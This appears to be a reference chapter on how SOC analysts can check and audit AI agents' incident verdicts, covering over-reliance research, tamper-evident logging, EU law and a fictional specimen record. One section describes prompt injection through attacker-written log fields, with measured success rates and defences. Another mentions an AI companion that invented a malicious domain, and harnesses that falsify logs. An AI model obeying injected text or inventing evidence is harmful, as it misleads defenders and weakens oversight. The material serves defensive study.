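Leaving aside the time it takes, having analysts review the emails with the AI's verdict shown is better than no review if a missed attack is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. Hiding the verdict is better still if a miss is at least 26 times as bad. Bono's scoring counted a miss as four times as bad, which favours no review.

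Few SOCs would have time to review all 880. They could instead review a random sample with the verdict hidden. A sample of 100 would contain two or three missed attacks on average.

The figure of 20 attacks in the last row may be too optimistic, because Bono created the wrong dismissals from attacks that the agent had recognised. Attacks that a real agent misses are probably harder for people to recognise too. Bono also works for Microsoft, whose product already closes emails it classifies as harmless, so the recommendation supports the product's existing design.

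### Was it the verdict or the reasons?

The trial cannot show whether the reasons did any harm. The Aware group had access to both the verdict and the reasons, and Bono does not report how many analysts opened the file with the reasons. Some may have followed the verdict without reading them. A fourth group that saw only the verdicts would have separated the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict.

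The order of the emails may also have mattered. In the Aware group, the wrongly dismissed attack always came after the five flagged emails, while in the control group it could come at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts. Its miss rate could settle whether order mattered, but Bono does not report it.

The false reasons also gave analysts little to check. In an example from the paper, the agent clears a newsletter because its sender, branding and unsubscribe options look legitimate and "all analysis found no evidence" of phishing. The text doesn't link to any evidence or describe the analysis. Real mistakes often leave evidence that analysts can find. For example, the university's agent reported a SQL injection, but the request turned out to be for an image file. An investigation record that links to its evidence might therefore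 protect analysts better than these paragraphs did, but the trial did not test one.

### When reasons persuade more than they inform

Researchers disagreed about whether explanations help long before this trial. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) for evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for evidence that they can help people use AI more efficiently. According to Liu and Gao's summary, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, which may reconcile these results. Fok and Weld's maze is the ideal case because a proposed path is much easier to check than to find.

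Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the opposite case, in which people can hardly check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants, in five groups of 25, judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

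| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, and weakly. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers,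 so a drop of seven points could easily be chance.

Participants misjudged which explanations helped them. Those shown the one-sided argument rated it helpful in 83 per cent of cases, more than for any other explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers. A SOC that chooses a report format by asking analysts which one they find most helpful could likewise choose one that leads them to accept more wrong answers.

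Two other experiments from 2026 also found that explanations did little to help people catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were better at telling good ones from bad ones.

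An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, had a much better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people recovered from 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only its prediction. They also agreed with more of its correct answers, though they still failed to recover from more than half of its errors. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step against the text.

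A SOC alert may not contain all the evidence needed to verify the AI's explanation. The analyst may have to query several systems to test one sentence, and that effort makes it tempting to accept a plausible explanation without checking it.

### What security staff say about trusting explanations

*Too Much to Trust?* reports a survey of 248 SOC practitioners and interviews with 24. Its main finding is that participants were willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and evidence-based. If analysts behaved this way at work, a convincing explanation could make a less accurate system more popular.

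The evidence for the finding is limited because the researchers asked people about their attitudes and did not measure whether they accepted wrong outputs. In the paper's clearest example, one analyst said extra information that was "60%" accurate would still save time in about 60 per cent of cases. This leaves out the harm in the other 40 per cent, which could include a missed attack.

The interviews are more useful as evidence of what analysts read. During triage, analysts looked first for a short summary, suspicious addresses or domains, and recommended actions, and one analyst reported ignoring long explanations. The researchers also drew a curve, based on their own coding of interview statements, in which trust rises with some explanation and falls with too much. The curve doesn't show how often the analysts were right.

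Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and asked them to rate five risks of using LLMs in a SOC. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Many participants wanted reasons and sources so that they could verify outputs. But one security engineer observed that an LLM can give sound reasoning even when it is wrong, and an analyst warned that its citations are not always reliable.

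A SOC manager described how analysts might gradually stop checking the tool's work. The tool works, so at some point they skip the review because that is easier, "and then they skip it again and again". An experiment lasting an hour or two would not detect this. The participants also expected tiredness, time pressure and inexperience, all common among tier-1 analysts, to make over-reliance worse.

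### Put the evidence within reach

If reasons are useful because they make a claim easy to check, the evidence should be close to the claim. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people from the general public to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. Two documents the AI had relied on were one click away on the same screen.

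Participants who saw only the AI's verdict and a certainty score used its wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 39.5 per cent for those who also got an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1 per cent for those who also got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that explanations increased or reduced over-reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents made up for the differences between the explanations.

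The explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence (55 to 57 per cent did in the groups with explanations, compared with 83 per cent in the group without). Skipping some of it may have been a sensible way to save effort, since the groups did about equally well. But a good summary can reduce the number of people who look at the source, which is a risk when the summary leaves something out.

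Convenience probably helped too. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources, but clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The links may have worked partly by looking credible. A row of log identifiers could likewise reassure an analyst who opens none of them.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study at a university SOC, suggests that working analysts also want evidence they can see. The researchers gave experienced analysts an AI companion that reported lookup results as text. The results were correct, but the analysts hardly used the companion, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. After four weeks, the researchers added a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The text-only model could not have generated the screenshot, so an analyst could confirm the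 result at a glance.

Analysts' use of the companion then rose from 1.4 per cent of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9 per cent in the last four. The screenshots may not account for the whole increase, because the companion also changed in other ways and analysts had used it on only three tickets before it included screenshots. In 90 per cent of the later tickets, analysts attached at least some of the screenshots to their own reports.

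More use doesn't mean analysts caught more errors. They sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets in the study. On one of these, an analyst asked where a suspicious domain had come from and learned that the companion had made it up. Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented domain from one that a lookup had returned.

Analysts never changed the companion's verdict from "benign" to "malicious". The companion may have been right each time it judged an alert benign, or the analysts may have relied on it too much. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to check.

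A screenshot shows only that a lookup returned a certain result, so it would not have helped 3CX's staff, whose clean VirusTotal result was genuine.

### Fewer facts and no recommendation

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to help people check alerts by choosing which facts to show them. The tool learned from simulated analysts which groups of network measurements were useful for different alerts. For a new alert, it shows the relevant measurements, typical past values, and SHAP scores for and against each kind of attack. It does not recommend an answer, in line with Miller's idea of evaluative AI.

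Thirteen people tested the tool, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified 65.4 per cent of alerts correctly when the screen showed all the measurements and 86.5 per cent when it showed only the tool's selection. They were also faster with the selection, taking 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. They had explanations both times, so the gain seems to come from removing distractions rather than adding reasons. They trusted the explanations slightly less with the selection, another sign that trust is a poor measure of whether a display works.

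In a third round, participants could switch between the selection and the full set, and accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent. Singh and colleagues always put this round last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Some participants also treated the two views as two versions of the AI that disagreed, and were unsure which to follow.

The study is small, with four alerts per person in each round. Selected evidence can also leave out the one fact that contradicts the AI's assessment, and an inexperienced user would have no way of knowing. In a SOC, the selected evidence should therefore come with the full search log, even if most analysts open the log only when something looks wrong.

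### Decide first, then look at the verdict

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to Liu and Gao, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance. But Singh and colleagues warn that delaying the recommendation can lead people to reject good advice, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI. Palod and colleagues cite a more recent comparison by Bo and colleagues (2025), which found that several kinds of intervention reduced over-reliance on LLM advice but did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice as well as rejecting bad advice.

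Hiding the prediction in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment had a similar trade-off. Having analysts decide before they see the AI's verdict is therefore most useful where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, and where there are few enough cases to allow the extra time. A SOC could do this for a sample of dismissed tickets and for alerts about its most important systems, and show analysts the verdict first for the rest of the queue.

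### Which parts of a record help an analyst check it?

Suppose the agent wrongly dismisses the clerk's ticket as late work through a VPN. Its record might contain any of these items:

| Item in the record | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The activity is consistent with normal remote work." | Nothing. The sentence names no evidence and can only persuade. |
| "Confidence: 95 per cent" | Very little, unless the SOC has compared past figures with outcomes. |
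| Several pages of the model's chain of thought | Look for a false step, if there is time to read it all. |
| The address lookup, shown beside the claim that the address belongs to the VPN | Confirm in seconds that the lookup returned this result. |
| "Best evidence against dismissal: VPN use does not explain the forwarding rule." | See the weak point at once, and call the clerk. |

The last two items are the most promising because they reduce the work of checking, and the last one also directs attention to where the verdict is most likely to fail. The evidence for them is indirect and comes mostly from students, members of the public and one SOC that measured use instead of errors. Better writing in the first item would make the ticket easier to close but no easier to check. A reader may not notice that a reason is missing, as with the analysts who explained their verdicts by repeating the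 alert's name.

A SOC can test its own format with Bono's method by taking old alerts whose causes it has established, attaching wrong verdicts to some of them, and mixing them into the queue, with a safeguard so that no real response depends on the analyst's answer. To reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 46 and 17 per cent, it would need about 40 wrongly dismissed attacks for each format it compares. The false reasons should include the kinds of mistakes its agent really makes, such as treating an empty result as proof of safety.

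## How is the record kept reliable, and what do standards and laws require?

Even if every log entry an AI agent cites matches its claim, an analyst can still be misled, because an intruder may have written those entries or deleted others. Someone may also change the investigation record after the agent finishes it, or the record may omit some of the agent's actions.

### When the attacker writes the evidence

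In the clerk's case, an intruder with full control of the laptop could erase its log, stop it from sending entries to the SIEM, or run a program that makes the clerk appear to be at work at 02:14. Entries that have already reached the SIEM are safer, because changing them requires access to another system. But an entry that was false when the laptop sent it is still false in the SIEM.

Many log fields also contain text that the attacker chose. For example, a web server records the address a visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's software sent, and a mail log may record the name of a new forwarding rule. An LLM reads this text alongside its own instructions and may obey part of it or accept it as a statement from someone in authority. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

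For example, an intruder could name the forwarding rule to make it look as if the IT department had approved it. If the agent reports that IT approved the rule and cites the mail log, the citation passes the existence and match tests and fails only the sufficiency test.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text misleads a model. They generated artificial logs of attacks, added misleading text to a field an attacker could control, and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The table gives the share of attacks in which the text misled the model, averaged over four kinds of text.

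| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Marking and a fixed choice of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The averages understate the problem because two of the four kinds of text rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would presumably use the other two. Those succeeded about 50 per cent of the time without a defence and about 24 per cent with the strongest defence.

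Most of the misleading summaries left the attack out or played it down, and few called it harmless, so software that looks only for the word "benign" would miss most of them.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and it had no search tools in this test. Newer models may resist attacks better, although an agent that runs its own searches also reads more text written by attackers. The rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the weakness remains wherever a model receives evidence and instructions in the same stream of text.

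One safeguard is to store the raw log entries apart from the model's summary, in a place where the model cannot change them. An analyst can then find what the summary left out. The record should also show who chose each value:

| Value in the clerk's case | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| Time of the sign-in | The mail service |
| Internet address | The mail service recorded it, but the visitor chose which computer to connect through |
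| Browser name | The visitor's software, which can send any text |
| Name of the forwarding rule | Whoever created the rule |

Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping this information visible throughout the interface and making the model cite the fields that support any "benign" verdict. The analyst would then see that the only evidence of IT's approval is a name the suspect chose.

To find out whether IT approved the rule, the analyst needs a source the attacker does not control, such as the change-ticket system or a phone call. A second log from the same laptop adds little, because the attacker could have altered both logs. An email to the clerk is worse, because the attacker may answer it.

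### How a hash chain reveals later changes

An intruder who reaches the SOC's systems, or an employee who closed the wrong ticket, may want to rewrite the investigation record. Append-only storage, such as AIDA's ledger, is meant to prevent this, but an administrator may still be able to alter the underlying files.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing even one letter of the text gives a completely different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises and logs the actions of AI agents. It calculates the hash of each entry as

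hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. For the clerk's ticket, the chain might work like this:

1. Entry 1 contains the search of the sign-in log. The software calculates its hash from a fixed starting value, the number 1 and the content.
2. Entry 2 states that the change-ticket query timed out. The calculation of its hash includes the hash of entry 1.
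3. Entry 3 contains the verdict, and its hash depends on the hash of entry 2.
4. Someone later changes entry 2 to "no change ticket found". Its content no longer matches its hash.
5. That person calculates a new hash for entry 2. Entry 3 still contains the old one, so the chain now breaks there.

To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every later entry. Anyone who controls the whole store can do this, because the calculation involves no secret. They can also delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

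The SOC can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to a place outside that person's control. *aiAuthZ* suggests locked cloud storage or a public log. Another option is a trusted timestamping service. It receives only the hash, adds the time and signs the two together, which proves that the record existed in that form by then. If the SOC sends a hash once a day, someone could still rewrite up to a day's entries undetected.

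Some researchers use a blockchain to keep the record reliable. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes one, but acknowledges that timestamping services and public logs may provide similar protection under different assumptions about whom to trust. It also warns that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log.

An access log lists who opened, exported or changed the record, and it should be kept on a separate system. If the hash chain reveals a change, the access log narrows down who could have made it. It can also show that an analyst approved a dismissal without opening the evidence.

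These safeguards can prove that nobody changed the record after a certain time, but not that the record was true when the agent wrote it. If a query timed out and the agent wrote "no change ticket found", the chain would protect that false statement.

### Comparing the record with a second log

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

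They also gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, it dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. If a SOC agent's harness did the same, an analyst would see no sign that the model had tried to run the searches in those replies.

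Careful reading of the log does not reliably find such problems. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 logs. The best AI reader identified 49 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, working three to a log and deciding by majority vote, identified 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent.

A second log worked much better. Separate software writes it at two points that the harness cannot avoid: its traffic with the model, and the programs it starts and files it changes. When the two logs are compared, anything only in the second log is an omission, and anything only in the harness's log is an invention or a rewrite. In 84 runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed the comparison rules beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

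In an earlier set, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs before the researchers added more exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write. All the agents were doing coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may be different for SOC agents.

The two recording points catch different problems. In one test, extra software changed a failed result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log, so the log of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The log of programs had recorded the original failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

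A SOC may already have a second log of this kind, because many SIEMs can record the queries they receive. If the agent has its own SIEM account and cannot edit that log, an analyst can compare the log with the searches in the investigation record. The agent left out any query that appears only in the SIEM's log.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that some independent source is necessary. In a SOC, the proof applies to the claim that the record contains every search the agent ran. The agent might have run three searches and recorded all of them, or run four and recorded the same three. The record is identical in both cases, so nobody can establish the claim from the record alone. Hashes and signatures don't help, because the fourth search was never recorded.

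Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, since one search that is in the SIEM's list but missing from the record is enough. If that list is missing too, Zhao's method returns "undecidable" and identifies the record that would have settled the question.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log for agents and states that completeness is not one of its goals. Zhao advises buyers who are told that a product has "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

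### Can someone rerun the investigation?

After a serious incident, somebody may want to repeat an investigation from months before. The record then needs to include:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the full instructions, and any approval rules in force at the time
- the version of each tool, with the description of it that the model received
- a snapshot of the data that the searches returned

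The searches are the easiest part to repeat because ordinary software normally gives the same output for the same input. When Zhao reran a rule-based checking tool with every component fixed at its original version, the output matched that of the first run byte for byte.

The model may investigate the same incident differently each time. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, the provider's computers may do the same calculations in a different order when they are busier, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word. A changed word can lead to a different search, and after that the two investigations may have little in common.

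The tools and data behind an assessment may also have changed by the time an analyst checks it. The provider may have retired the model, and the SIEM may have deleted old entries or received late ones. VirusTotal may now flag a file it once cleared, as happened with the 3CX app, which it cleared in March and was flagging a few weeks later.

Rerunning the model on the saved search results, instead of letting it search again, ensures that every run uses the same data. If ten reruns produce seven dismissals and three escalations, the original verdict was unstable and deserves little weight. If all ten agree, the verdict is stable, but the model may be making the same mistake every time, so the analyst still has to check the evidence.

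### Storage and privacy

The agent's own text takes up little space. At AIDA's 37,000 tokens per alert, 10,000 alerts a day would produce about 1.5 gigabytes of text daily. A second log adds to this. Dai and colleagues' version needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times their space, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

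Privacy is a harder problem. The clerk's record shows when and from where the clerk works, and it might include copies of invoices. Zhao recommends that a second log contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who can read it and for how long.

Each entry in a hash chain depends on the one before, so deleting personal data could break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive details and calculating each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of those details. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted details but keeps the hashes, so analysts can still verify the chain.

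After that, the record can prove that the agent dismissed the ticket, but nobody can check whether the dismissal was right. The remaining hashes may also reveal erased details. For example, if one covers only an email address, anyone with a staff list can hash every address on it and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the system erases that value along with the details.

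A SOC should account for intrusions that are discovered late when it chooses the retention period. If it deletes the evidence behind dismissed tickets after 30 days and discovers an intruder after 90, it cannot find out why the agent dismissed the first alert.

### What forensic standards ask for

A SOC in Europe is likely to encounter guidance from NIST, two international standards from ISO and IEC, and two EU laws, the AI Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. None sets out the form of an argument in as much detail as Directive 203.

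| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61 Rev. 3 | Guidance | Evidence, a log of the investigators' actions, and an analysis of the cause |
| ISO/IEC 27037 | Voluntary standard | Evidence, and a log of how people handled it |
| ISO/IEC 27042 | Voluntary standard | Evidence, and enough of the reasoning for someone else to examine it |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, but not yet applicable | Event logs only, and only for high-risk systems |
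| NIS2 | Law | Conclusions, with some supporting evidence if available |

NIST's guidance (Nelson and colleagues, April 2025) replaced a 2012 version and applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to incident response. Under that framework, investigators should establish what happened and why, record what they did, and preserve the integrity and provenance of both their records and the incident data. An agent's log of tool calls would cover much of this if the SOC protects it from later changes.

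NIST's 2006 guide to forensics, SP 800-86, is more specific about reasoning. When an event has several plausible explanations, the guide recommends considering each in the report and methodically trying to prove or disprove each one.

ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers finding, collecting and preserving digital evidence. Under this standard, people who handle evidence should document their actions and be able to justify them. For the clerk's sign-in entry, the record would include who or what exported it, when and with which tool, and where the copy has been since.

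ISO/IEC 27042 covers the analysis and interpretation of evidence after it has been secured. According to its summary (ISO/IEC, 2015), it gives guidance on recording enough information to permit independent scrutiny and on how an investigative team can demonstrate its competence. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to demonstrating competence might be its results on old alerts whose causes the SOC has established. The standard has been under review since April 2026, but the 2015 edition is still current.

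### Does the AI Act apply to a SOC agent?

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

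Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would show whether a particular claim about a system is true. A log showing that analysts clicked "confirm" also does not prove that they understood what they were confirming.

The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. In September 2026, Zhao found that the logging standards were still unfinished. One from ISO and IEC was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval.

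An ordinary SOC agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk applies this exclusion to a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff. The page lists the system as not high-risk and notes that it operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

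The same page does class an AI system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions about shutting down parts of the grid. For the general conditions, the page refers readers to draft guidelines. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the Commission issued these in May 2026 and that they are not binding.

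The answer is less certain for an agent that does more than investigate. Under the amended Act, a component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health or safety. An agent that can disconnect the computers controlling a water plant might meet that definition. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a system outside the infrastructure category could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Annex III also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, which could cover an agent that a SOC uses to rate employees as possible insider threats.

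### NIS2 reporting deadlines

NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, through each country's national law. It covers significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Under the directive as the EU adopted it in 2022, an organisation that becomes aware of such an incident must send the authorities:

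- an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious act
- a notification within 72 hours, with an initial assessment of severity and impact, and indicators of compromise if available
- a final report within one month of that notification, with a detailed description and the likely root cause

The organisation does not have to submit the reasoning behind its conclusions, but it will need that reasoning if the authorities ask questions. The early warning may rest on a provisional assessment that later evidence overturns. The investigation record should therefore include each version of the assessment and the evidence available when it was made.

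The deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, but it is unclear under the directive whether an AI agent's unread verdict counts as awareness. If the agent reports a takeover at 02:40 and the analyst opens the ticket at 09:00, more than six of the first 24 hours may have passed. The record should include both times.

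## What would a complete record look like, and how would an analyst question it?

A complete investigation record for the clerk's ticket would fit on about two pages. The specimen below was written for this reference, not produced by an agent, and its log entries, version numbers and other details are fictional.

The specimen's contents largely match what practitioners ask for. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) reviewed 13 guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good analysis report. Their criteria include a clear main conclusion, explicit assumptions, and enough detail for a third party to review the work. Their criteria also include a persuasive conclusion, but the specimen doesn't attempt this because a wrong conclusion can be persuasive too.

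### A specimen record

The first screen contains the conclusion and the main reasons to doubt it.

| Field | Entry (ticket 48213, version 1) |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | An intruder very likely controls the clerk's mail account. |
| Proposed action | Switch off the forwarding rule and end the account's open sessions. Lock the account if an analyst agrees. |
| Timeline, 17 November | 02:14 sign-in; 02:21 forwarding rule; 02:23 alert; 02:31 change-ticket query fails; 02:40 assessment |
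| Key inference | An intruder has an obvious use for a rule that sends invoices out of the company. A clerk working late seldom does. |
| Probability of a takeover | 86 per cent |
| Strength of the evidence | Low. Two inputs are guesses, and one query failed. |
| Open gap | Did IT have work planned on this mailbox? The query timed out. |
| What would change the verdict | A change ticket that covers this rule, or a business reason that the finance department confirms |
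| Human decision | None yet |

The next screen lists every search, with the raw results attached.

| No. | Query (local time) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Sign-in log, user=clerk, 18 Oct 02:15 to 17 Nov 02:15 | 64 entries, one of them (S-90417) from 203.0.113.45 |
| Q2 | Address registry, 203.0.113.45 | The address belongs to a hosting company. |
| Q3 | Mailbox audit log, mailbox=clerk, action=new-rule, 17 Nov 00:00 to 02:30 | One entry (M-22086) |
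| Q4 | Laptop log, device=FIN-07, known password-stealing programs, 10 Nov 00:00 to 17 Nov 02:30 | Empty. The agent did not check that the laptop was sending logs. |
| Q5 | Change tickets, mailbox=clerk, 16 to 17 Nov | Failed. The query timed out three times. |

The last screen sets out the argument.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | At 02:14, the account signed in from a hosting company's address that it had not used in the previous 30 days. | Q1 and Q2 |
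| Claim 2 | At 02:21, a new rule began forwarding invoices outside the company. | Q3 |
| Assumption 1 | Whoever signed in at 02:14 created the rule. | Timing only. The agent has not compared session identifiers. |
| Assumption 2 | Finance staff very rarely create such rules. | A guess of 0.2 per cent |
| Hypothesis: clerk using a VPN | Rejected for now | Late work would not explain the rule. |
| Hypothesis: IT job | Open | Q5 failed. |
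| Hypothesis: fraud by the clerk | Open | The agent has not investigated it. |
| Versions | Model 4.1, instructions 14, SIEM connector 2.8, change-ticket connector 1.3 | The agent software's own log |

### Five checks, in order

The analyst opens the ticket at 09:00, after the rule has been forwarding invoices for more than six and a half hours. Intruders often move faster than that. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* cites a CrowdStrike average of 29 minutes for criminals to spread beyond the first machine they enter. The analyst therefore switches off the rule and ends the open sessions, since both steps are easy to undo, and then calls the clerk, who doesn't answer.

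Locking the account would stop the clerk from working, so the analyst questions the record first. If the account could approve payments, it would be better to lock it immediately and question the record afterwards.

1. Open the log entry behind the decisive claim. This is the forwarding rule, because the sign-in alone would leave a takeover unlikely. The analyst opens entry M-22086 in the mail service itself and finds that it exists and matches the claim. Its session identifier is the same as the one for the 02:14 sign-in, so assumption 1 is now a fact, although the entries still don't show who was using the session.

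2. Check that the laptop log was working. The analyst searches it for any activity at all and finds that the last entry is from 9 November, the day before the agent's search period began. The empty malware search is therefore no evidence either way. The 86 per cent doesn't change, because the agent had left this search out of the calculation. The analyst adds the laptop to the list of gaps and asks a technician to examine it.

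3. Rerun the failed query. The analyst copies the text of the change-ticket query from the record, and this time it runs. Tsegai and colleagues name change records and approved maintenance among the facts that could settle ambiguous alerts but that AIDA had no tool to look up.

4. Try the strongest harmless explanation. Apart from an IT job, this is that the clerk was working late through a VPN and created the rule for a business reason. If so, the company's VPN log should contain a session at 02:14, and someone in finance should recognise the outside address. The VPN log has no such session, which rules out the company's VPN but not a private one. The analyst sends the address to the finance manager.

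5. Look for a source that the agent never searched. The analyst compares the five queries with the SOC's list of sources for account alerts. The mail delivery log is on the list, but the agent didn't use it. It could show which invoices have left the company and whether the clerk recently received a phishing email.

The first and fourth checks address weaknesses that *LEGION* measured in agents' reports. Between 28 and 39 per cent of the addresses, domains and other indicators that agents reported did not belong to the attack. The benchmark's designers deliberately added harmless late-night sessions and sign-ins by travelling employees, which are hard to tell from an account takeover without knowing the employee's habits.

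### If the query finds an authorised job

Suppose the query returns a change ticket for moving the finance department's invoices to an outside processing company. The probability of a takeover then falls to about 8 per cent. That is still too high to dismiss the alert at a cost ratio of 100 to 1, so the analyst checks whether the ticket covers this activity.

According to the ticket, a contractor's server would sign in to each finance mailbox between 02:00 and 03:00 on 17 November and create a forwarding rule. The server address in the ticket matches the sign-in, and the forwarding destination matches the rule. An IT employee opened the ticket on 12 November, five days before the sign-in, and confirms the job by phone. The finance manager also recognises the outside address.

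The result of Q5 changes the verdict. Claims 1 and 2 are still true, but they are no longer evidence of a takeover. The analyst turns the rule back on, dismisses the alert, and adds a second version of the assessment without deleting the first. The human decision might read: "Dismissed at 09:24 as an authorised job. Reopen if this address signs in to an account outside the finance department."

Writing down the reason also helps with later alerts. In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts closed 26 tickets as benign after the AI companion had called them uncertain. Fifteen of these had the same cause, a type of network tunnel that students at that university often set up. The analysts knew this, but none of the companion's tools could provide that information. A SOC that gives such facts to its agent should set an expiry date for each one, because an attacker could eventually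 use an outdated one to avoid detection.

### If the query finds nothing

Now suppose the query runs but returns no tickets. The analyst searches for a ticket known to exist, to confirm that the system is working, then changes Q5 from failed to empty. The probability of a takeover rises only to about 90 per cent, and the verdict stays the same.

The mail delivery log settles the case. It shows that the clerk received a message at 16:47 the previous afternoon with a link to an imitation of the company's sign-in page, and that the rule forwarded 14 invoices before the analyst switched it off. The clerk calls back, remembers entering the password on that page, and denies creating the rule.

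This new entry and the call confirm what had been "very likely a takeover." The analyst locks the account and resets the password. Two colleagues received the same message, so the analyst also opens tickets for their accounts. The agent's verdict was right, but its record did not show that anyone else was at risk.

### Short and full forms

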